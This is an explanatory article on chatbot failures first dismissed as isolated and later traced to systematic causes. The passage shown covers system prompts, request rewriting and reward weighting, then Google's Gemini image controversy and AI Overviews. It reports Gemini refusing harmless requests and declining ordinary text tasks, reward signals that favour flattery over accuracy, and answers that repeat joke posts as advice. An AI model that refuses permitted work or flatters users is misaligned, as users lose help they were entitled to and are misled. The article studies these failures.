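# Chatbot failures first treated as isolated and later traced to systematic causes

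## How a deployed chatbot is built, and what would count as a systematic cause

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also posts on the social network X. All of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Since 2024 several of these products have failed in public, and their developers have had to explain why. Their first explanations were often narrower than what came out later. Some developers first called the failure an edge case, a rare result of unusual questions, while others admitted a fault at once.

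A chatbot product has many parts besides the language model, and a fault in any of them can produce a bad answer.

### From message to answer

Suppose a hypothetical city library runs a chatbot on its website, and a reader types, "Is room 1650 free on Friday?" Before the question reaches the model, the library's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a longer text the developer writes to steer the answers. The system prompt might contain the opening hours, a request for short replies and the line "Treat four-digit numbers as years." The model receives the system prompt and the question as one continuous text.

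Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. A developer can change this prompt without retraining the model. After a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It started restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

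Outsiders often cannot read these system prompts. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their leading models, while xAI had published Grok's after an incident that May. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off.

Some products also rewrite the user's request, so the model works from text the user did not write. The practice matters most for pictures, where a fuller description tends to give a better result. OpenAI connected its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT filled out vague requests, removed the names of public figures and gave the people in a scene specific attributes. It also warns that rewriting can alter the meaning of a request, and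 that early versions at times added people to a scene. In Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a one-line request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, becomes a paragraph about bow ties, brushstrokes and the direction of the light. That rewriter is on by default for several versions of Google's Imagen model. Customers who use DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's cloud cannot switch the rewriting off, and the result varies from run to run.

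The next step may be retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages or posts and gives them to the model as material. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that the summaries at the top of its search results come from a language model working together with its ranking of web pages, and that they should contain only information that top results support. An answer based on a retrieved page can be wrong because the page was wrong or because the model misread it. In the library example, the line about years causes the model to search mistakenly for events connected with the year 1650, and the search returns a notice for Friday's talk on Oliver Cromwell.

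The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic keeps only the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999 (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Suppose the library's answer has reached "The talk on Friday is", and the candidates are "free" at 0.70, "full" at 0.25 and "cancelled" at 0.045, with thousands of other words sharing the last 0.005. The running totals are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.995, so with a threshold of 0.99 the software draws from only those three words.

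Because of this draw, the same question can get different answers. A screenshot shows that a chatbot can give a particular answer, but it is very little evidence of how often it does. Failed attempts to reproduce the answer are also weak evidence. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in twenty, it will still answer correctly in all of ten fresh attempts about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

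Filters can check what goes into a model or what comes out of it, and they can hide a failure without removing its cause. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used lists of blocked words, a classifier on incoming messages and another on finished images. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI wanted several layers because each one misses some requests. For example, a user could ask for "red liquid" and get past a check that would have caught "blood". xAI announced a check on output in July 2025, saying in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

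Beneath these layers, serving software and hardware run the trained model and deliver its answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and splits each model across tens of chips or more, so even picking the most likely next word requires coordination between machines. An error at this level can spoil the output of a model that was trained correctly. In February 2024, for example, ChatGPT produced gibberish because of wrong calculations that arose only "in certain GPU configurations", according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). GPUs are the processors that commonly run such models.

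### How training shapes the answers

The model acquires its general abilities in pre-training. It predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the developer's software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers repeat this stage often, so a product can change considerably while its name stays the same. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each with new post-training.

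In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with ideal answers, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. One example for the library might pair a question about a lost card with a polite, two-sentence reply. After training on enough of these, the model gives polite, two-sentence replies to questions that weren't in the examples. It also picks up whatever else the examples have in common, including phrases that nobody meant to teach. If another model wrote the examples, the model being trained can learn that model's habits too.

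In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a request, one or more reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, and OpenAI stressed that the balance between signals shapes the resulting behaviour. In the simplest arrangement, with two signals, the total score is *a* × correctness + (1 − *a*) × friendliness. Suppose a curt, correct answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for friendliness, and a charming, vague one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *a* at 0.8, the curt answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66. With *a* at 0.5, the charming one wins by 0.75 to 0.60, so training favours the vague answer even though nobody asked for vagueness.

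The people who write the examples, design the scores and draft the system prompt all work from company policy on what a chatbot may say, so a bad rule can do as much harm as bad code.

### Edge cases and systematic causes

In engineering, an edge case is an input at the margin of what the designers planned for. OpenAI used the phrase in 2023 for harmful pictures that DALL·E 3 had produced in a few situations, such as nudity in a medical context. Publicly explaining a failure as an edge case implies that it occurs only on rare or unusual inputs and that it reveals little about the product's ordinary behaviour. A systematic cause is an identifiable part of the system (an instruction, a reward, data, a policy or code) that makes a failure more common across many inputs.

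A rare failure can have a systematic cause. Suppose the library's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day, and 30 of them contain a four-digit number that is not a year, such as a room number, a shelf mark or the title of the novel *2666*. The line in the system prompt causes wrong answers to 27 of those 30. Multiplying the share of questions that contain such a number by the failure rate among them gives an overall failure rate of 0.003 × 0.9 = 0.0027, or about one question in 370. That is very rare, but the same line is in the prompt for every question, and the next reader who asks about a room with a four-digit number will probably get a wrong answer too.

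Google wrote that the bad answers in its search summaries had come up "generally for queries that people don't commonly do", but that its engineers had still found patterns in them and made more than a dozen technical changes. The unusual condition can also lie outside the user's prompt. One of the bugs that Anthropic traced in 2025 gave wrong results only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (how many requests the hardware handles together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A low failure rate is therefore poor evidence about the source of a fault, although it is good evidence about how many people the fault reached.

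### Three tests of a systematic cause

The first test is whether the failure clusters where the suspected part is active. The library might also have a phone app whose system prompt lacks the line about years. If questions about numbered rooms go wrong 90% of the time on the website and 5% of the time in the app, the cause is probably something that only the website has. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) makes this comparison for its models' unusually frequent use of the word "goblin". One optional personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. Such figures need some care, since people who choose a playful setting may also ask different questions. The suspected part may still be the cause if the failure also appears where that part is inactive, because, as OpenAI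 pointed out, reinforcement learning can spread a habit beyond the condition in which it was rewarded.

The second test is whether the failure appeared, or grew, when the part changed. If the library added its line on a Monday, the logs should show the wrong answers starting then. Timing is hard to interpret because developers seldom change one thing at a time. OpenAI's update of April 2025 combined several changes, and the three bugs that Anthropic found had overlapped within a few weeks. Publicity makes timing even harder to interpret. Once a screenshot spreads, thousands of people try the same question, and the number of failures jumps even if the rate per question has not changed.

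Removal is the strongest of the three tests because it is closest to an experiment. The library's staff delete only that line and put the same thousand questions to the chatbot again. If the failure rate drops, then rises again when they restore the line, few other explanations remain. Developers responding to a scandal rarely change one thing at a time. They may delete the suspect part, add a filter and change the system prompt within hours, so nobody can tell which step helped. A removal with no measured drop in failures is only a precaution. For example, Anthropic withdrew a change from its Sonnet 4 model although it had been unable to reproduce the suspected bug there.

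The developer holds most of the evidence for all three tests, including logs, dates of changes and earlier versions of the model. Outsiders can question the chatbot, compare its answers and read the system prompt if it is public. Otherwise they depend on the post-mortem, the developer's published account of what caused an incident and how the problem was fixed. A post-mortem that gives failure rates from before and after the fix deserves more trust than one that only gives a cause.

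### Five kinds of first statement

A first statement is the developer's earliest public explanation of an incident, including posts by its executives and staff. Five kinds of first statement recur, and one statement can be of several kinds.

- Claiming rarity: a Google spokesperson put bad search answers in May 2024 down to "generally very uncommon queries", as Morris reported in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (2024).
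- Blaming users: Musk wrote in July 2025 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).
- Narrowing the scope, which concedes a fault but confines it to part of the service: Anthropic wrote in September 2025 of "a small percentage" of requests to one Claude model, wording that Willison quoted in *Anthropic status* (2025).
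- Blaming one unauthorized act: xAI attributed Grok's behaviour in May 2025 to an "unauthorized modification", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).
- Admitting the fault: OpenAI gave initial details of its April 2025 update within days, including "why it was a miss".

Any of these can be accurate, and none of them rules out a systematic cause. An unauthorized line in a system prompt, for example, is a systematic cause for as long as it stays there.

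The eight episodes run from February 2024 to April 2026. One of them joins two incidents at different companies.

| Dates | Product and developer | What users or reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini (Google) | Historically inaccurate pictures of people |
| May 2024 | AI Overviews (Google) | Absurd or dangerous advice in search results |
| 24–29 April 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Excessive flattery and agreement |
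| 14–15 May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Replies about "white genocide" to unrelated questions |
| 8–9 July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic posts |
| April to August 2025 | Meta's chatbots (Meta) | Sexual conversations open to underage users |
| 20–21 February 2024; August to September 2025 | ChatGPT (OpenAI); Claude (Anthropic) | Gibberish from ChatGPT; degraded answers from Claude |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Frequent, unprompted mentions of goblins and other creatures |

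## Google Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, at the start of February 2024. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February and introduced a paid tier the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Users typed a request into the chat, and an image model called Imagen 2 produced the picture. Within three weeks, users were complaining that the people in the pictures often did not fit the request, and that Gemini would not draw white people at all when asked to. Google first described the problem as one of historical accuracy, but its executives conceded much more over the next two weeks.

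### The pictures and the first statements

The post that drew attention to the problem was about a user's requests for pictures of Australian, American, British and German women. All four requests produced women with darker skin, as Schoon reported in *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation of historical people*. Others then tried historical subjects, and by 21 February people were sharing pictures of the US Founding Fathers as people of color. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced results for a German soldier of 1943 and for a medieval British king, although the user had asked for a "historically accurate depiction" of the king.

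The other complaint was about refusals. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gemini drew Black, American Indian and Asian people on request but declined to draw white people. Fox News Digital asked several times for a picture of a white person and got a similar refusal each time, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*. Gemini's stated reason was that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes".

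Some requests produced historically accurate pictures. When Robertson, a reporter for The Verge, asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, Gemini returned groups of almost entirely white men. These results may have differed from the failures because of chance, the exact wording of the request or a fix that Google had already begun. Google gave no failure rates that would help to distinguish between these explanations.

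Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, responded on X on 21 February that Google was aware of "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and was working to fix them immediately. He added that Google designed its image tools to reflect its users around the world, and that it would continue to do so for open-ended requests such as a person walking a dog. He said historical subjects had "more nuance" and that Google would tune the system further for them. Google's communications team posted a shorter statement the same day, describing the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures as "generally a good thing" that was "missing the mark here".

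Both of Google's statements admitted a fault, and neither claimed that it was rare, but they limited it to historical images. That left out the refusals and the four women in the first viral post, whose pictures Krawczyk defended as not incorrect. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Krawczyk, "You straight up refuse to depict white people," as quoted in BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'*.

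A claim that these failures were rare would have been hard to defend. Silver's *Google abandoned "don't be evil"* pointed out that the request for Nazi soldiers had apparently involved no elaborate attempt to trick the chatbot, and that Google should have expected people on the internet to make it. Such requests were made in ordinary language, though they may have been a small share of all requests.

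On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people and promised an improved version soon, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

### Raghavan's two causes

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search engine and several other products, gave a fuller explanation a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He named two causes. The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The second was that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had refused harmless requests because it classed them as sensitive.

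An untuned image model asked for football players may draw the same sort of person every time, because that sort dominates its training pictures, so the developer tunes it to vary them. This works well when the user has left the matter open. A request for a German soldier of 1943 also doesn't mention ethnicity, but the date and the country largely determine it. A rule that varies people whenever a request doesn't mention ethnicity, with no exception for such cases, will vary the soldier too and produce a wrong picture.

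An over-cautious model produces no picture at all. A user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, has specified the person's race, and Raghavan agreed that Gemini should draw what the user describes. A model that treats any mention of race as a possible request for a stereotype will refuse. The exception for historical subjects that Krawczyk had promised would correct the picture of the soldier but would not prevent this refusal.

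Raghavan's second cause does not fully account for the refusals. If the model had become too cautious about race in general, it should have declined "a Black teacher in a classroom" (another of his examples) about as often as it declined the white veterinarian, but The Washington Times did not find that pattern. Raghavan did not explain what made the caution one-sided or what had changed "over time". That phrase could refer to the months of development before the launch or to an update after it, and each would point to a different part of the system. "Tuning" is also vague, since it could mean post-training, a line in a system prompt or a step that rewrites requests.

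*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, a news report carried by the Florida television station WSVN, called Raghavan's post a "partial explanation". In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the intentions Raghavan had set out but called the explanation disingenuous, because it did not explain how the behaviour had come about or how Google could have failed to notice it. Raghavan also reminded readers that all large language models hallucinate, meaning they sometimes present false statements as fact. That is true, but it fits poorly with his own diagnosis, which was that Google had set out to vary the people in the pictures and the system had done so where it should not have.

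Google's repair gave outsiders no way to check either cause. Turning off all pictures of people stopped both the inaccurate pictures of soldiers and the refusals, so it did not show which cause had produced which problem. PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. Google took about six months to restore it.

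Google let Gemini make pictures of people again in August 2024, after replacing Imagen 2 with a new model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had also made unspecified technical improvements, extended its evaluation sets and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad output. Paying customers got early access, in English only. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

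### Whether Google knew before the launch

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "We definitely messed up on the image generation" in remarks at AGI House in San Francisco, and he mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

Other accounts suggest that somebody had noticed problems. In *Google's Culture of Fear*, Mike Solana of the news site Pirate Wires cites unnamed people close to the project who told him that the Gemini team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. A year later a former employee told the magazine Wired about a different warning, as summarized in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025). Employees who tried the image model without its restrictions had found that the word "rapist" tended to produce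 dark-skinned people. They asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether.

The two warnings concern opposite faults, and both could be accurate. A team that had seen the untuned model draw racist stereotypes had a strong reason to push it hard the other way, and a team short of time might then test the correction much less than the original fault. This would also fit Brin's remark. But the evidence is anonymous recollections, one set published by an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity programs, and Google has not confirmed either warning.

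In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, former employees interviewed by Block and Reingold (2024) attributed the failure to a corporate culture that put diversity above excellence. This claim about motive might explain why nobody objected to a bad rule, but it does not identify which part of the system contained that rule.

### How rewriting could put the wrong people in a picture

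Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. Most outside accounts explained it as request rewriting, which had precedents. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, critics complained that requests for "CEOs" usually produced white men. That July, according to Ars Technica, OpenAI began to insert words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into requests without showing the user. Ars Technica's reporters noticed something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

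Solana published the most detailed description of Gemini's version, again from unnamed employees. His example was the request "show me an auto mechanic", which went through the following steps:

1. Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
2. The smaller model turns the one request into several. One asks for an Asian mechanic in overalls, laughing, another for an African American woman with a wrench, and another for a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
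3. The image model checks the new requests against safety rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. The image model draws the pictures, checks them against the safety rules again and returns them to the user.

A request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 would go through the same four steps. If the rewriter adds "Asian" in the second step, the image model receives a request for an Asian German soldier and draws one. It cannot distinguish the user's words from the added ones. Writing "historically accurate" in the original request may not help, because the rewriter can keep that phrase and still add an ethnicity.

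In Solana's account, the rewriter learned its habits from examples. A third language model wrote them, working from a text several pages long that described what Google wanted on diversity. Google then trained the rewriter on these examples with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If the habit was in the rewriter's weights, changing Google's instructions to leave historical subjects alone, the fix Ars Technica suggested, would not have been enough. Google would have needed new examples with historical exceptions and another round of training.

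Users outside Google found some signs that requests were being rewritten. One person on X claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe how it added terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary", though a chatbot's own account of its instructions is weak evidence. A screenshot reproduced by Know Your Meme is more interesting because the user had not asked Gemini about itself. The user asked for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined, then offered a written description that would include the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The simplest explanation is that someone else's words had been added to the request before Gemini answered it. This doesn't fit neatly with Solana's account, in which the rewriting happens after the chat model has passed the request on, so the actual arrangement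 may have been different. The evidence is also limited to a single screenshot.

Krawczyk and Raghavan acknowledged that Google aimed to show a range of people, but neither mentioned rewriting requests or inserting words into them. Raghavan also acknowledged that the tuning had overshot and confirmed that Google had built the feature on Imagen 2. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* advertised an interview in which Hassabis would discuss why Gemini rewrites requests to show more diversity, but the wording was Platformer's. The rewriter that Google offers its cloud customers makes it plausible that the Gemini app also rewrote requests, but does not show that it did so in February 2024.

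Rewriting of users' requests is therefore a likely cause of the wrong pictures, though only Solana's sources describe the arrangement of three language models. Rewriting explains the refusals less well. On 22 February, Platformer attributed them to rewriting and guessed that they were a bug, not a policy. Raghavan agreed the next day that Google had not wanted them, but he gave over-caution as a separate cause. His explanation fits the refusals better, because Gemini answered those requests with a paragraph about stereotypes, which a rewriter that only adds descriptions to a request would not produce.

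Rewriting users' requests to vary the people shown has a reasonable defence. A chatbot usually does not know who is asking or whom the user expects to see, so varying the people in a set of pictures makes it more likely that one will suit. Rewriting also offsets the skew in the training pictures without the cost of collecting new ones. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people responsible had probably lacked the time or resources to do it. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) found that attempts to correct image generators had backfired, with some still failing to vary people and others varying them where it made no sense. It left open whether rewriting requests could ever be enough without better training data.

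### Gemini's text answers

After the pause, critics turned to Gemini's written answers. Asked to compare Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's, it answered that there was "no right or wrong answer", according to The Press and Journal. A U.S. Senate letter (2024) from Cynthia Lummis, Michael Lee and J.D. Vance cited that comparison and another reply in which Gemini would not acknowledge that Hamas had been designated a terror organization. The senators relied for the Hamas example on a post by Silver, who had shown ChatGPT giving a very different answer to the same question.

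Mowshowitz collected many more cases in *The Gemini Incident Continues*. Gemini would give advice on earning money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not from Bitcoin. It would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that God endowed people with them. In one exchange that got 2.6 million views, it would not make the case for having children. Mowshowitz thought the best evidence came from pairs of parallel requests where Gemini accepted one and declined the other. Refusing both would have been annoying but would not have suggested a preference.

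Mowshowitz also acknowledged that the single cases were weak evidence. Gemini sometimes refused a request and then accepted the same one for no apparent reason, and after a week of publicity many users were hunting for embarrassing replies. Google was also changing the product, so even a genuine refusal in February could be impossible to reproduce in March. When Mowshowitz repeated some of the questions on the following Tuesday, Gemini wrote a birthday toast to Jeff Bezos it had earlier declined to write, and it produced a half-hearted argument for having children. It still would not recommend eating more meat.

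The Hitler comparison is weaker evidence of a political lean than its fame suggests. When Ajit Pai, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler, it gave the same kind of evasive answer, as it did for every other head of the agency. This looks like a general habit of avoiding verdicts on public figures, even when the result is absurd.

Google said very little in public about this. On 27 February its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff about "problematic text and image responses in the Gemini app", calling some of them biased and "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed the memo in full. Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing, but he did not name a cause. Google confirmed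 to Hetzner that the memo was genuine but declined to comment further (*Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, 2024). More than three months later the senators complained that Google had still made no public statement about the text answers.

Brin said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that it had not intended this. He added that anyone who tested a text model deeply enough, including ChatGPT or Musk's Grok, would find answers that seemed far left. He also claimed that Gemini was now at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested, and he invited listeners to try it. Pictures of people were still unavailable, so the improvement they could try was presumably mostly in the text.

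These comments bear on a little-noticed line in Raghavan's post, where he described the Gemini app as "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products". The text answers do not refute this, because they came from the same app, but they show that the trouble extended beyond the image feature, the only thing Raghavan had apologized for. Semafor's reporter agreed with Raghavan about the models and blamed the software guardrails on top of them. But he also blamed errors in fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. If fine-tuning was at fault, the app and the model were less separate than Raghavan suggested.

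Three explanations could connect the pictures with the text. One is a single tuning choice that affected both. That could explain the refusals. The chat model probably wrote both the short lectures about stereotypes and the evasive answers about politics, and one round of post-training could have made it too cautious in both. It cannot explain the diverse soldiers if they resulted from rewriting users' requests, because a step that adds ethnicities to picture requests cannot affect an answer about Hamas. Solana's sources also said that Google handled safety slightly differently for pictures and text.

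A shared policy, applied separately to pictures and text, would explain more of the record. The people who wrote the rewriter's examples and the people who trained the chat model could have followed similar company guidance without sharing any code. Pichai's promise to update the product guidelines also suggests a shared policy, although companies often make such promises after an embarrassment.

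The resemblance could also be partly accidental. If Brin was right that rival chatbots lean the same way, some of the lean must come from something the companies share, such as training text from the web, rather than from a rule at Google. But Brin had an obvious interest in making that claim, and Silver's comparison shows that ChatGPT answered some questions differently from Gemini.

A good test would be to ask the model the same pairs of mirror-image questions before and after post-training, and with and without the app's system prompt. If the lean was there before post-training, that would point to the raw training text. If it appeared only in the app, the system prompt would be the most likely cause. Neither Raghavan nor Pichai published such a comparison. Without one, a shared policy is the best guess for the text answers, but the evidence for it is much weaker than Google's own admission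 about the pictures.

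## Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

In May 2024, three months after pausing Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, Google put AI-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza, eating rocks every day, and cooking chicken to only 102°F. Google had admitted a fault at once in the Gemini case, but this time it began by calling the failures rare. No other episode has a clearer example of the edge-case defence.

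### The "uncommon queries" defence

On 23 May, Morris printed Google's full statement, in which a spokesperson said that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries, and aren't representative of most people's experiences", and that Google would use "these isolated examples" to refine its systems. "Uncommon" describes the queries, while "isolated" implies that the wrong answers were largely unrelated. Uncommon queries could still produce wrong answers that were related to one another.

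In a statement to 9to5Google soon afterward, Google no longer called the examples isolated. It said that "many" came from uncommon queries, and that others were doctored or could not be reproduced. It also said it was using the examples to develop "broader improvements to our systems", some of which had already started to roll out.

Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* replied to Google that only some of the queries were odd. Google's testers had probably never asked whether gasoline could go into spaghetti. But people had also got wrong answers about the race and religion of US presidents, and about how to make cheese stick to pizza. Platformer called these straightforward uses of Google that the older search engine had handled without trouble.

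### How a joke became an answer

Google's software first determines whether a query should get an overview. If so, a customized version of the Gemini model summarizes pages that the search engine has found. Basing the summary on those pages makes the model less likely to invent facts, but it does not prevent errors when the supporting page is a joke.

The glue answer began with a search about cheese not sticking to pizza. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced it to an 11-year-old Reddit comment in a thread about the same problem. The commenter suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce, promised that it would add "a little unique flavor" and said they liked Elmer's school glue. The sentence that went viral included the quantity of glue but left out the remarks that made the joke obvious.

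404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* connected the answer to Google's $60 million-a-year deal with Reddit. The deal may not have mattered, since an ordinary web search could also have found a public Reddit thread.

The advice to eat rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Platformer confirmed that overviews were recommending one to three rocks a day. Hardly anyone has written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat, so a search for "How many rocks should I eat?" had very little to draw on. The overview linked to a copy of The Onion's article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The Onion's name would have warned most readers that the article was a joke, but the same text could pass for expert advice on a geology company's site.

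Some errors came from misreading accurate sources rather than repeating jokes. When asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google answered that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. The university's page, as Morris reported, accurately listed alumni who shared a president's name, but the model had missed the sentence that explained this.

These traces are better evidence than anything outsiders had about Gemini's pictures, because anyone could compare the wording of the answer with that of the page.

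### Reid's explanation

On 30 May, Google published a longer account, which Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* attributes to Liz Reid, Google's new head of Search. Reid wrote that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other language models do. When they went wrong, she wrote, it was usually because they had misinterpreted a query, misread a nuance of language on a web page, or had little good information to draw on.

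She called the shortage a "data void", a topic with little high-quality content, and used the rocks question as her example. She wrote that "practically no one" had asked it before the screenshots spread, and invited readers to check this on Google Trends, a public tool that shows how often people search for something. She also acknowledged that overviews had repeated "sarcastic or troll-y" forum posts, including the one about glue, and that they had misread web pages in a small number of cases.

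Reid said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. "Those AI Overviews never appeared," she wrote. Platformer also reported that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, but thought this hardly mattered given how strange the real answers were.

Reid described some of the dozen or more technical changes that followed. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries, cut back on satire and humour, and limited user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. She wrote that Google looks for updates that help "broad sets of queries", including ones it hasn't seen yet, rather than only fixing queries one by one.

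### How far rarity excuses the errors

Google had a reasonable case that the queries were rare. Its testers could not have tried every question millions of people would ask, and Reid said that some searches seemed designed to produce errors. The viral screenshots were not evidence that such queries were common, because people had picked them for their absurdity. Google had also tested overviews before the launch on samples of typical queries and on a share of real traffic.

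Testing on typical queries reveals little about unusual ones. Each unusual query may come from only one person in a million, but together such queries can make up a large part of a search engine's traffic. Reid mentioned the "many novel searches" that came with millions of users. Data voids are also most likely on topics that few people have written about, so the feature was weakest on the unusual queries that Google had tested least.

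Ordinary questions could also expose these weaknesses. A search about pizza can turn up a forum joke, and a model that overlooks a qualifying sentence on a university's page can overlook one on a hospital's page. Google treated the errors as groups with common causes when it made changes.

Google's broad fixes do not prove that the failures were common, because changing a filter is often easier than correcting answers one at a time, even when the problem is small. Google published no error rates from before and after the changes that would settle the question. Reid wrote only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows a passage taken from a web page, and she gave no figure for either. Google was probably right that most of the viral queries were uncommon, but "isolated" was the wrong description. Its software was poor at judging whether a page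 was serious and what the page meant, and that could spoil answers to many different questions.

### What "one in every 7 million" counted

Reid's post said Google had found content policy violations in "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that produced an overview. This figure counted only overviews containing information that was "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", not all incorrect ones. An overview that gives Andrew Jackson a degree from 2005 is wrong, but it probably doesn't violate the policy. Google could have answered 10% of these queries incorrectly and still reported the same figure.

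The figure counts unique queries, so a question asked 50,000 times counts once, and the figure does not measure how many people saw a harmful answer. It also includes only the violations that Google found, and Reid did not explain how the company had looked for them or whether it counted the glue answer as one.

### The glue answer returns

In June 2024, developer Colin McMillen noticed that a search for "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced an overview recommending glue. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reported that the source was now a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result, and a featured snippet repeated the advice. By the time 9to5Google tried the search, Google seemed to have turned off overviews for it. Android Authority covered the recurrence on 12 June in *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends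 adding glue to pizza again* (2024).

This query was even rarer than the original, and it assumed that glue belongs on pizza. The recurrence is still informative because Google's new limits on satire and forum posts could not have prevented it. The source was now a news report that quoted bad advice to mock it. To use the report properly, the model had to distinguish the article's own claims from those it merely repeated, the same kind of distinction it had failed to make on the university's page. Each new article about the glue also gave the search engine another page that matched the question.

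Google may have reduced the number of bad answers mainly by showing fewer overviews. Roytburg reported an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the data, saying they came from a narrow set of queries that did not represent its traffic. Showing fewer overviews would protect users but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

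### How accurate overviews are now

Outside researchers have since published the kind of measurements Google had not published. They measured different things, and AI Overviews can do well on one measure and still do badly on another.

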